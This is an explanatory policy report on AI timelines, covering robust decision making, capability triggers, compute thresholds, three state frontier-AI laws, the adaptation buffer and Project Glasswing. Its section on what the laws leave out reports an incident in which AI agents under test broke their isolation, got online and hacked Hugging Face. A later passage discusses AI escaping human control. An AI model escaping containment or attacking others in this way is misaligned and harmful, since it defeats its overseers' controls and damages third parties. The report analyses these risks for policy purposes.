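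Under-preparing is therefore a worse error than over-preparing when a measure is cheap and works. This claim is strongest for measures such as hiring evaluators and much weaker for expensive restrictions with uncertain benefits, so a government has to compare the two errors separately for each measure.

### Robust decision making

Both rules rank a fixed list of options. *Robust decision making*, a method developed at RAND, instead uses the options' weaknesses to design better ones. It grew out of an argument about prediction in 1982, while a British fleet was on its two-month voyage to the Falkland Islands. Sceptics at RAND challenged its combat-simulation modellers to predict how the war would go. The modellers declined, saying their models were for insight, not prediction, and the sceptics questioned the value of such insights.

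Lempert, Popper and Bankes, in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, give one answer. Instead of asking what the long-term future will bring, planners examine a vast range of plausible futures and look for near-term actions that hold up across them. The method has five steps:

1. List the goals, the options, the uncertainties, and a model of how they connect.
2. Run every option through many possible futures.
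3. Find out what the futures in which an option fails have in common.
4. Compare the trade-offs, including how likely the bad futures would have to be to justify a different choice.
5. Design a better option, usually one that changes as evidence arrives, and test it in the same way.

One early study compared carbon taxes with subsidies for clean technology across 1,611 scenarios. Each matched the economic record from 1950 to 2000, but their emissions by the middle of this century differed by up to a factor of ten. A combination of taxes and subsidies was the robust choice.

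In the AI example, preparing fully now costs 60, and waiting costs 100 if progress is fast. A third option is to spend 5 on monitoring and, if warning signs appear, another 70 on preparing in a hurry. With only the original two futures, this option looks best because its worst regret is 15, compared with 40 for waiting and 60 for preparing now.

The next step is to look for a future in which the plan fails. This plan fails if progress is fast and the warning comes too late, because the government then pays for the monitoring and still suffers all the damage. It could reduce this risk by starting only the slowest parts of the preparation now, for 20, and spending another 45 if a warning comes in time. Suppose this early work would limit the damage to 60 if no warning came in time. The table shows the losses.

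| Option | Slow progress | Fast, with warning | Fast, without warning | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 100 | 100 | 40 |
| Prepare fully now | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Monitor, then hurry | 5 | 75 | 105 | 45 |
| Start the slowest parts now | 20 | 65 | 80 | 20 |

If a warning could come late, monitoring alone has a higher worst-case regret than doing nothing. Starting the slowest parts now isn't the best option in any single future, but it is close to the best in all of them.

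The staged plan isn't the right choice for everyone. Suppose that warnings come in time in half of the fast futures. A government that puts the chance of fast progress at 20% would have an expected loss of 20 from waiting, 22 from monitoring and about 31 from the staged plan of starting the slowest parts. At 50%, the figures are 50, 47.5 and about 46. The staged plan is a sensible compromise for people who can't agree on the odds, but someone with good reason to believe the 20% figure would expect to lose less by waiting.

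### RAND's framework for AI

In April 2026 Sarma and colleagues applied similar reasoning to AGI. They recommend some investments whatever the timeline: technical expertise inside government, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways to track trends in capability, and forums for international coordination. These are useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030, in 2050 or through some entirely new method. (The shared policy proposals of rival camps include several of them.)

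Other policies make sense only under a particular assumption about when AGI will arrive. Strict near-term safety requirements make sense if AGI is close, while a wait-and-see approach to jobs makes sense if it isn't. Sarma and colleagues want governments to state these assumptions openly and revisit them as evidence arrives.

They also match each field of policy to a different signal:

- **Security policy should respond to demonstrated capabilities.** A model that can help someone design a pathogen is dangerous as soon as it exists, so officials need access to models before release. Here the RAND team accepts the argument from unequal costs, because evaluation is cheap compared with being caught unprepared.
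- **Labour policy can respond to observed effects**, such as lost jobs, falling wages or rising productivity.
- **Research investment doesn't need a signal.** Research programmes and computing infrastructure take years to build, so stopping and starting with every new forecast would waste money.

Labour policy is the hardest of these to get right. Retraining programmes and better unemployment insurance take years to set up, so Sarma and colleagues say that governments should build them before the losses appear. It can also be unclear whether AI is causing job losses, as with America's missing white-collar jobs. Governments that wait for proof might not get it until the damage is done, but if they act on the job figures alone, they might address the wrong problem.

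The RAND team admits that the framework has a more basic limit. Some leaders of AI companies expect human-level AI between 2026 and 2029, and if they are right, many of the recommended preparations won't be ready in time. The team concludes that governments should begin immediately and prioritise whatever they can do quickly. In the formula, a programme that takes five years has an r of almost zero if AGI arrives in two. A belief in very short timelines is therefore a reason to fund fast measures, but it can weaken the case for slow ones.

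### Triggers and trip wires

A plan that changes with the evidence needs a *trigger*, an observation specified in advance that prompts a review or a change of policy. An *if-then commitment* also specifies the response: if a model can do X, its developer or the government will do Y. Several AI companies have safety frameworks of this kind, which call for stronger safeguards if a model has particular dangerous capabilities.

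Sarma and colleagues suggest rethinking long timelines if AI either completes several-week software projects without help or substantially automates more than half of AI research. Neither had clearly happened by December 2026.

Yet the same RAND report says governments are unlikely to act on "trip wires" that set off automatic responses. AI has passed professional exams, saturated difficult benchmarks and won over consumers very quickly, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people dispute what it means when a model crosses them, and the right response depends on unforeseen circumstances. The report therefore favors triggers that start a reassessment.

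The historical evidence for this doubt is weaker than it looks, because governments had generally not promised to do anything when AI passed an exam. The point about disputed thresholds is stronger. METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it treated cheating. If a government had promised to act at 40 hours, officials could have argued that the model was either well below the trigger or far above it. A usable trigger has to specify the test, the version, the scoring rule and the measuring organisation.

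It also has to leave enough time to respond. If a response takes m months and the capability doubles every d months, the right level for the trigger is

trigger level = dangerous level / 2^(m/d)

Suppose a government wants new rules in force before models can do 400-hour tasks, and needs a year to write them. If time horizons double every seven months, it can set the trigger for action at about 120 hours. If they double every 3.6 months, the trigger has to be 40 hours, and a government that chose 120 would get only about six months' warning. The lower trigger is safer, but if the doubling time turns out to be seven months, it will go off almost a year earlier than necessary. Acting that early is tolerable if the trigger only starts a review, but much less so if it automatically imposes expensive rules.

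How often officials review AI progress also matters. At the faster rate, time horizons grow tenfold between annual reviews. Sarma and colleagues think annual assessments would be too slow if transformative AI is only a few years away, and they want officials to follow several indicators in real time.

### Computing thresholds and how they age

Most of the triggers that legislators have written into law are based on computing power. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

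A computing threshold is practical because a developer knows roughly how much computing it plans to use, so it can tell before training whether the law will apply. But *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points out that no research shows models above 10²⁶ operations to be especially dangerous. The figure appeared in an earlier California bill, SB 1047, as a rough way to capture the generation of models after GPT-4.

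Such a threshold becomes less accurate in both directions. It misses capable models that need less computing. OpenAI's o1-mini, for example, beat many frontier models at mathematics and programming in 2024 and was almost certainly below the threshold. If the computing needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year (Anson Ho's best guess), a model that needed 10²⁶ operations when California passed SB 53 in September 2025 would need only 10²⁵ a year later, and a developer could build an equally capable model that the law doesn't cover.

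As training runs grow, the threshold also covers an increasing number of ordinary models. A developer whose largest run is a tenth of the threshold, and whose runs grow fourfold a year, will cross it in about 20 months, perhaps with a model far behind the frontier. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that this would distract regulators, who are short of technical staff, from the systems that matter most.

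Even counting the operations is difficult. It is unclear whether to include the computing used to generate training data or run failed experiments, or whether a more efficient successor designed by a covered model should be covered too. States could answer these questions differently, and a developer might choose a way of counting that keeps its total just below the threshold. Outsiders would struggle to notice, since Costa's audit found no public estimate of training computing for any closed model released in 2026.

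Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather regulate the company than the model, using a trigger such as annual spending on AI research. This approach would stay useful for longer, because there are few companies at the frontier and they are easy to identify. It could also cover activities such as protecting secret algorithms, but it would miss a small company with a dangerous model.

The state laws combine criteria for the model and the company. Their heaviest duties apply only to developers of frontier models that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Revenue is a poor proxy for research spending, because a start-up could raise billions from investors and train a frontier model before it had many customers.

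California has at least planned for its definitions to become outdated. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) requires the Department of Technology to recommend updates by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, although the legislature would still have to adopt them. In the law's findings, the legislature also acknowledges that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. SB 53 is therefore aimed at the frontier as it moves, while the hospital's problem is a fixed level of capability.

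### What three state laws let governments see

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as a national standard in practice, because the biggest developers operate in all three states. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes their shared elements as inspiration for a possible federal bill. The table draws on the texts of SB 53, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. New York's law and the first parts of Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027.

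| Information | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large developers' safety frameworks, published online | Yes | Yes | From 2028 |
| Confidential summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reports of critical safety incidents | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From 2028 |
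| Official yearly report on incidents, without names | From 2027 | From 2028 | From 2029 |

SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have required audits and 72-hour reports. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the legislature left both out of the narrower law that followed. Illinois has now brought them back, so the states seem to be tightening their rules a little with each new law.

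The summaries of internal risk are probably the most valuable item for planning, because without them officials might learn nothing about a model until its release.

The laws also turn the companies' own if-then commitments into legal duties. Each large developer must write a framework that defines the capability thresholds that could signal a catastrophic risk and describes how it will reduce the risk if a model reaches them. In New York, a company that breaks its framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. But the company can change the framework if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days, so it could raise a threshold just before its next model crossed it. The Illinois auditors will check whether a company complied with the law and its framework, but that won't show whether the thresholds were safe.

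### What the laws leave out

None of the three laws explicitly requires the figures that would show how fast AI is improving. Developers don't have to report how much computing they used, how their models scored on a common set of tests, or how much of their research AI now does. The summaries of internal risk might include some of this, but a government couldn't rely on them to learn when AI was doing half of the research at a leading company.

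The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. It covers theft of a frontier model's weights only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign state stole a model and used it quietly for espionage, the developer might have no duty under these provisions to report the theft. This is a serious gap for anyone trying to judge who has access to frontier capabilities.

A recent incident shows how much the wording matters. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) describes how OpenAI tested the hacking skills of a group of AI agents in July, most of them running an unreleased model, with some safeguards switched off. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they found a way to communicate, got onto the internet together and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

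Nobody seems to have been killed or injured, and the damage was apparently far below the $1 billion in the laws' definition of a catastrophic risk. The incident would then count only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, outside a test designed to produce such behaviour, and in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue for a long time about whether it met those conditions, but a planner would want to hear about the incident either way.

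Even when a company reports something, few people will see it, because the laws exempt incident reports and internal-risk summaries from public-records requests and let companies redact what they publish. There are good reasons for secrecy, since a detailed account of a model's hacking skills could help attackers. But it may also leave each state with information that the others lack. Narayan suggests sharing the reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use.

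Governments also need staff to read them. New York's new oversight office made its first full-time hire in September 2026, a little over three months before the RAISE Act takes effect (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The investments RAND recommends on any timeline include technical staff. The Act charges large developers for the office's running costs, so money shouldn't be the main obstacle.

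Adding the missing information would meet the test used earlier, because it would put little burden on companies even if progress turned out to be slow. They already know how much computing they use and whether anyone has stolen their weights. Measuring how much research AI does would take more work, but OpenAI and Anthropic already publish their own estimates.

None of this gives much warning to people outside government. The hospital will get published frameworks, companies' summaries of their own risk assessments, and a yearly report with the names removed. New York's first such report is due in January 2028, by which time an open-weight model will probably have matched the best hacking ability any model had in December 2026.

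## How can the time before a capability spreads be used?

When a company first demonstrates a dangerous capability, most attackers can't use it yet. If openly available models will match it within months, governments can try to prevent that or use the time to make the capability less harmful. Toner calls this period the *adaptation buffer*, a term that reflects a preference for the second approach.

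### Why restriction gets harder

Toner accepts much of the case for strict controls. AI is improving quickly at programming and scientific research, and advanced models could make it much easier to attack a power grid or release a new disease. Some people would try, nobody can reliably stop them yet, and one success could kill thousands. Many people conclude that the only solution is to keep such models away from most of the world indefinitely. Toner disagrees, for three reasons that build on each other:

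1. The danger comes from a fixed level of capability.
2. The cost of reaching that level keeps falling, so every year more people can reach it.
3. Controls must therefore cover more and more people, which makes them more invasive and less effective.

The speed of this process depends on how fast the amount of computing needed to train a model falls. Suppose training a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips today. If the amount needed falls tenfold a year, which is Anson Ho's best guess, the same model will take 1,000 chips in two years and ten in four. Inspectors could watch every data centre with 100,000 chips, but not every office with ten. If the amount only halves each year, reaching ten chips takes about 13 years, and controls could work for much longer.

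*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes an opposing strategy. Governments would track advanced AI chips as they do enriched uranium and keep them from terrorists and other rogue actors. Developers would protect their models' weights from theft and add safeguards against misuse. The strategy would also rule out some releases, for example publishing the weights of a model with the skills of an expert virologist.

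Controlling advanced chips is somewhat like controlling uranium, because chips are physical objects that few companies can make, so governments can count them. But the computing power needed for a given AI capability shrinks every year, unlike the amount of enriched uranium needed for a bomb. Toner imagines a world in which the amount of uranium shrank too. Inspectors would start with large enrichment plants and end up investigating anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. A model's weights are also much easier to copy than a bomb, and once they are public, tracking the chips that trained them doesn't limit who can get them.

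Hendrycks and colleagues, whom Toner reads as wanting to restrict access indefinitely, also write that nonproliferation buys time to build resilience and isn't a permanent solution, so the two sides are closer than they first seem. Toner has likewise found in conversation that many supporters of nonproliferation, when pressed, want to delay open releases by a year or two while defenders prepare. The remaining dispute is mostly about how much freedom and money a delay is worth.

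### Five to eight months of exposure

Suppose that a defensive programme takes T months. It begins w months before anyone demonstrates the capability, open-weight models match it L months after the demonstration, and developers delay their release by a further s months. Then

exposure = T − (w + L + s)

or zero if the result is negative. AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders, and its July estimate for hacking was four to seven months. A twelve-month programme that begins on the day of the demonstration therefore leaves five to eight months in which attackers have the capability and the defences aren't finished.

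| What happens | Exposure with a four-month lag | Exposure with a seven-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| The programme begins on the day of the demonstration | 8 months | 5 months |
| Officials take three months to approve it | 11 months | 8 months |
| The developer holds back the weights for two weeks, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3 | 7.5 months | 4.5 months |
| The programme begins three months before the demonstration | 5 months | 2 months |
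| Developers delay open release by three months | 5 months | 2 months |
| It begins three months early and release is three months late | 2 months | None |

These figures treat the programme as useless until it is complete, which is too pessimistic for many kinds of defence. If a hospital secures its systems at a steady rate over T months, the average system is exposed for

(T − L)² / 2T

The average system is exposed for 2.7 months with a four-month lag and one month with a seven-month lag. Because of the square, the first extra month of buffer reduces exposure the most. Going from four months to five cuts the average system's exposure by about 19 days, while going from 11 to 12 cuts it by about one day. The hospital can reduce its risk further by securing its most dangerous weak points first.

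In the formula, a month of warning is worth as much as a month of delay, but earlier warning restricts nobody. Companies can provide it by testing whether their models help novices with dangerous tasks. Toner thought such tests had already given clear warning about known pathogens when OpenAI reported that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices create them. But a warning can be wrong, in which case some of the money spent preparing is wasted, or it can come too late. In 2025, forecasters underestimated progress on the hacking benchmark more than on any other they forecast.

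Delaying a model's release is more certain to help, because the capability already exists and selected defenders can use it during the delay. But each developer can delay only its own models. If Moonshot waits three months and Z.ai publishes an equally capable model after one, the defenders' head start lasts only one month.

### Three places to stop the harm

*Adaptation* includes far more than fixing software. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) traces harm through five steps: someone develops a capability, others get access to it, someone uses it dangerously, that use causes an initial harm, and the harm leads to wider damage. Restrictions act on the first two steps, while adaptation takes those as given and acts on the other three through avoidance, defence and remedy.

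Avoidance makes dangerous use harder or less attractive. For attacks on hospitals, international agreements could make it easier to prosecute hackers. Defence makes an attack less likely to succeed, for example by fixing flaws or letting fewer employees open sensitive records. Remedy limits the damage after a successful attack, through backup systems, compensation and rehearsed repairs. The downtime procedures at AnMed and JPS Health were a remedy because they let staff keep working after the computers went down.

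The three kinds of measure multiply each other's effects. A hospital's expected loss is roughly

attempted attacks × share that succeed × damage from each success

If avoidance, defence and remedy each halve one of these numbers, the expected loss falls to an eighth. None of the three measures has to be perfect, which is a major advantage over a strategy that depends on keeping every copy of a model secure.

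Some measures also take much longer than others. A hospital could rehearse running for a week without computers long before it could replace all its old scanners. When the best defence would take longer to build than the buffer lasts, remedies deserve more of the early effort.

Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle in which people identify a risk, choose a response, carry it out and measure the result. In one of their examples, society took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood, because knowing about a risk doesn't give anyone the money or authority to deal with it.

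### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic began a large real-world test of the idea. It withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public and gave selected defenders access through Project Glasswing so they could find and fix flaws in important software. About 50 partners had access at first (Davison, 2026, *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*), and Anthropic expanded the programme in June.

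The restriction created a buffer. In late July, Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on a joint British and American assessment of hacking ability, compared with an average of 76.2% for the top American models (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Openly available models caught up with Mythos Preview by 4 November at the latest, when Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. The buffer therefore lasted at most seven months, and a twelve-month programme that began with Glasswing would have had at least five months left when the buffer ended.

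Defenders found flaws much faster than they fixed them. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that VulnCheck counted 217 flaws fixed and 4,866 more reported in Anthropic's public ledger. Anthropic's own dashboard lists 629 fixes out of 5,087 reported flaws (Anthropic, 2026). According to *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026), the counts differ because Anthropic includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, while VulnCheck included only those with the status "fixed". Neither figure includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft quietly fixed in their own products.

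Even on Anthropic's figures, the backlog grew quickly. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post to a security mailing list, preserves the dashboard's numbers from May.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Not known to be fixed | 1,499 | 4,458 |
| Share fixed | 6% | 12% |

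Between those dates, maintainers received about 650 reports a month and released about 100 fixes. At that rate, they would need almost four years to clear the backlog even if Anthropic sent nothing new. The figures in the second column are from two days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights.

The danger is somewhat smaller than the backlog suggests, because not every report describes a real or serious flaw. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports straight to maintainers without an outside check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for every report. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, had received 45 reports by early November. Of the 34 he had published, 19 weren't vulnerabilities, six were minor and nine awaited assessment. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that attackers had exploited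 only two of the 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic. That is reassuring about the published flaws, but it is little evidence about the unfixed ones that Anthropic has reported privately. VulnCheck also sells vulnerability data, so it benefits if people trust its count over Anthropic's.

The main shortage was of people. Claude had produced 37,966 possible flaws, but outside security firms had checked only 6,376. They confirmed 94% of those, and Anthropic says many confirmed flaws still haven't reached maintainers for lack of people to handle them. Maintainers, many of them volunteers, must then write each fix, and users must install it. Searching for more flaws does little good while these later steps are backlogged.

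Checking each report before sending it may help. Cornelißen runs a much smaller AI search for flaws than Anthropic's and sends maintainers evidence they can reproduce. The search has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. These results come from Cornelißen's own project, and popular programs like curl receive far more reports than most, so the method might not work as well at Anthropic's scale. Still, before the next capability spreads, a government would probably do more good by paying reviewers and maintainers than by paying for more searches.

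Restricting access also disadvantages some defenders. A hospital outside the programme couldn't use Mythos Preview to inspect its own network, and had to hope that partners would find the flaws that mattered to it. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* reports that Anthropic had replaced this arrangement with three tiers of access by October. Wider access lets more organisations defend themselves, but each new customer also gives attackers another possible route to the model.

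### Broken codes

In one case from cryptography, defenders used the time very well. HAWK was a candidate for an American standard for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. It was designed to resist future quantum computers and had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026 Anthropic published an attack on HAWK that Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found in 60 hours at a cost of about $100,000. The attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys, measured in bits. Each bit doubles an attacker's work, so losing half the bits cuts that work by far more than half.

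HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). They could act so quickly because nobody had deployed it, which meant there was no fix for maintainers to write or hospitals to install.

Replacing a code that people already use is much slower. RSA, a widely used encryption method from the 1970s, is secure only if nobody can factor a very large number. In September Stephen Weis of Anthropic used Claude to help factor an 896-bit RSA number, and concluded that many organisations with large collections of data-centre chips could now break 1024-bit keys. Longer keys solve that problem, but someone has to find every old device that still uses short ones. The HAWK case is therefore a good argument for attacking new standards with the best available AI before anyone adopts them.

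More recent discoveries are harder to handle because the details are secret. OpenAI and Anthropic told the US government about new cryptographic weaknesses, and in early December The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause this research. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (5 December 2026) announced no pause. The companies said they believe the findings pose no immediate threat to the public. They also said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

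Secrecy delays a capability's spread only until someone else makes the same discovery. It can also prevent defenders from using that time, since an organisation can't replace a weak code if it doesn't know which one is weak. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay in one country or a few laboratories. Her position seems right if the people who can design and install replacements learn the secret, but if only intelligence agencies learn it, the delay may mostly help them read other people's messages.

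### The case for resilience, and the replies

Kapoor and Narayanan go further than Toner in criticising restrictions. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they respond to the journalist Derek Thompson, who argues that AI's dangerous abilities can surprise even its developers and that this justifies extraordinary government action, such as blocking product releases. They reply that nuclear nonproliferation took decades of diplomacy, inspections and even military force, even though there was a physical bottleneck to control. They think a strict regime for AI would need licences for capable models and limits on publishing weights, and that governments would keep demanding more restrictions as training got cheaper.

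They also think that a defence that depends entirely on keeping models scarce would be brittle, because one discovery that makes training cheap could defeat it everywhere at once. *Resilience*, which they define as the capacity to withstand and adapt to harm, spreads defences across society and works against attackers whether or not they use AI.

Kapoor and Narayanan's best historical example is software that automatically searches for security flaws. These tools have for years been far better than unaided people at finding flaws, and anyone could download them. Governments didn't restrict them, and they became standard for defenders, who had the advantage of full access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that earlier changes in computer security were painful, and that schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk during this one.

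The example is imperfect because the older tools only found flaws, and a skilled person still had to plan and carry out the attack. Kimi K3.1 Pro can complete a whole attack on a small simulated network by itself, and AISI found that it didn't refuse any of the hacking tasks. Experience with tools for experts is therefore a poor guide to what happens when people without those skills can also launch attacks.

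Defenders may also be too slow. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Henry Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI points out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. He was answering Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, who had said that a system that stops one attack can go on to stop millions. Papadatos's objection applies equally to Kapoor and Narayanan, and Glasswing supports it, because defenders left most of the reported flaws open even with a head start and the best available model.

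Kapoor and Narayanan concede that American governments have neglected resilience because it requires legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies, while a president can restrict a company by acting alone. But this is also a reason to doubt their plan, since a government that can't organise resilience in normal times may not manage it in five months. Telling it to become more competent doesn't provide a defence in the meantime.

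For hacking, the most sensible policy is probably a short delay at the frontier, with most of the effort going into fixes and recovery. Defenders are slow, but that doesn't show that strict nonproliferation would work better. A few months is too short for a hospital to replace its old scanners, and keeping hacking models scarce for several years would require the cooperation of China, where developers publish the best open-weight models.

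The case for restriction is stronger in biology, because a pandemic would do far more damage than a typical cyberattack and some defences are slow. Screening orders for synthetic DNA can be set up quickly, but other defences on Toner's list, such as a universal flu vaccine, could take many years. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that an attacker would still need materials, equipment and practical skill, and that governments can make those harder to get now. Bernardi and colleagues add that removing a model's knowledge of viruses would also hinder the scientists who fight them. Even so, if a model could replace most of the missing skill, publishing its weights before the slowest defences were ready could not be undone. In that case, Hendrycks and colleagues' red line makes sense, even for someone who rejects similar limits on hacking models.

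### When there is no buffer

If developers misjudge an open-weight model's capabilities, they can't recall it after release. A capability can also spread without a new release. Toner worries that someone might find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave defenders no time to prepare.

Fast progress can also make buffers overlap. If a new danger appears every five months and each needs its own twelve-month programme, governments will be running an average of 12/5 = 2.4 programmes at once, probably with the same few experts working on all of them. Toner is pessimistic about society's chances if several such threats arrive together with economic disruption and conflict between states.

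The buffer also doesn't protect against whoever has the capability first. A state with its own frontier laboratory can attack while everyone else is still preparing. The same problem arises if an AI system escapes human control, because the first system able to escape is already dangerous, possibly before its developer has released it. Toner explicitly leaves this risk out of the argument, and is much less confident that people could adapt to it. But Bernardi and colleagues apply their framework to a slower loss of control, in which institutions gradually hand important decisions to AI. Their defences include requiring human approval, which works only while people can still refuse.

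Hugging Face had no time to prepare before OpenAI's agents hacked it in July 2026, because most of the agents were running an unreleased model. It defended itself partly with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model.
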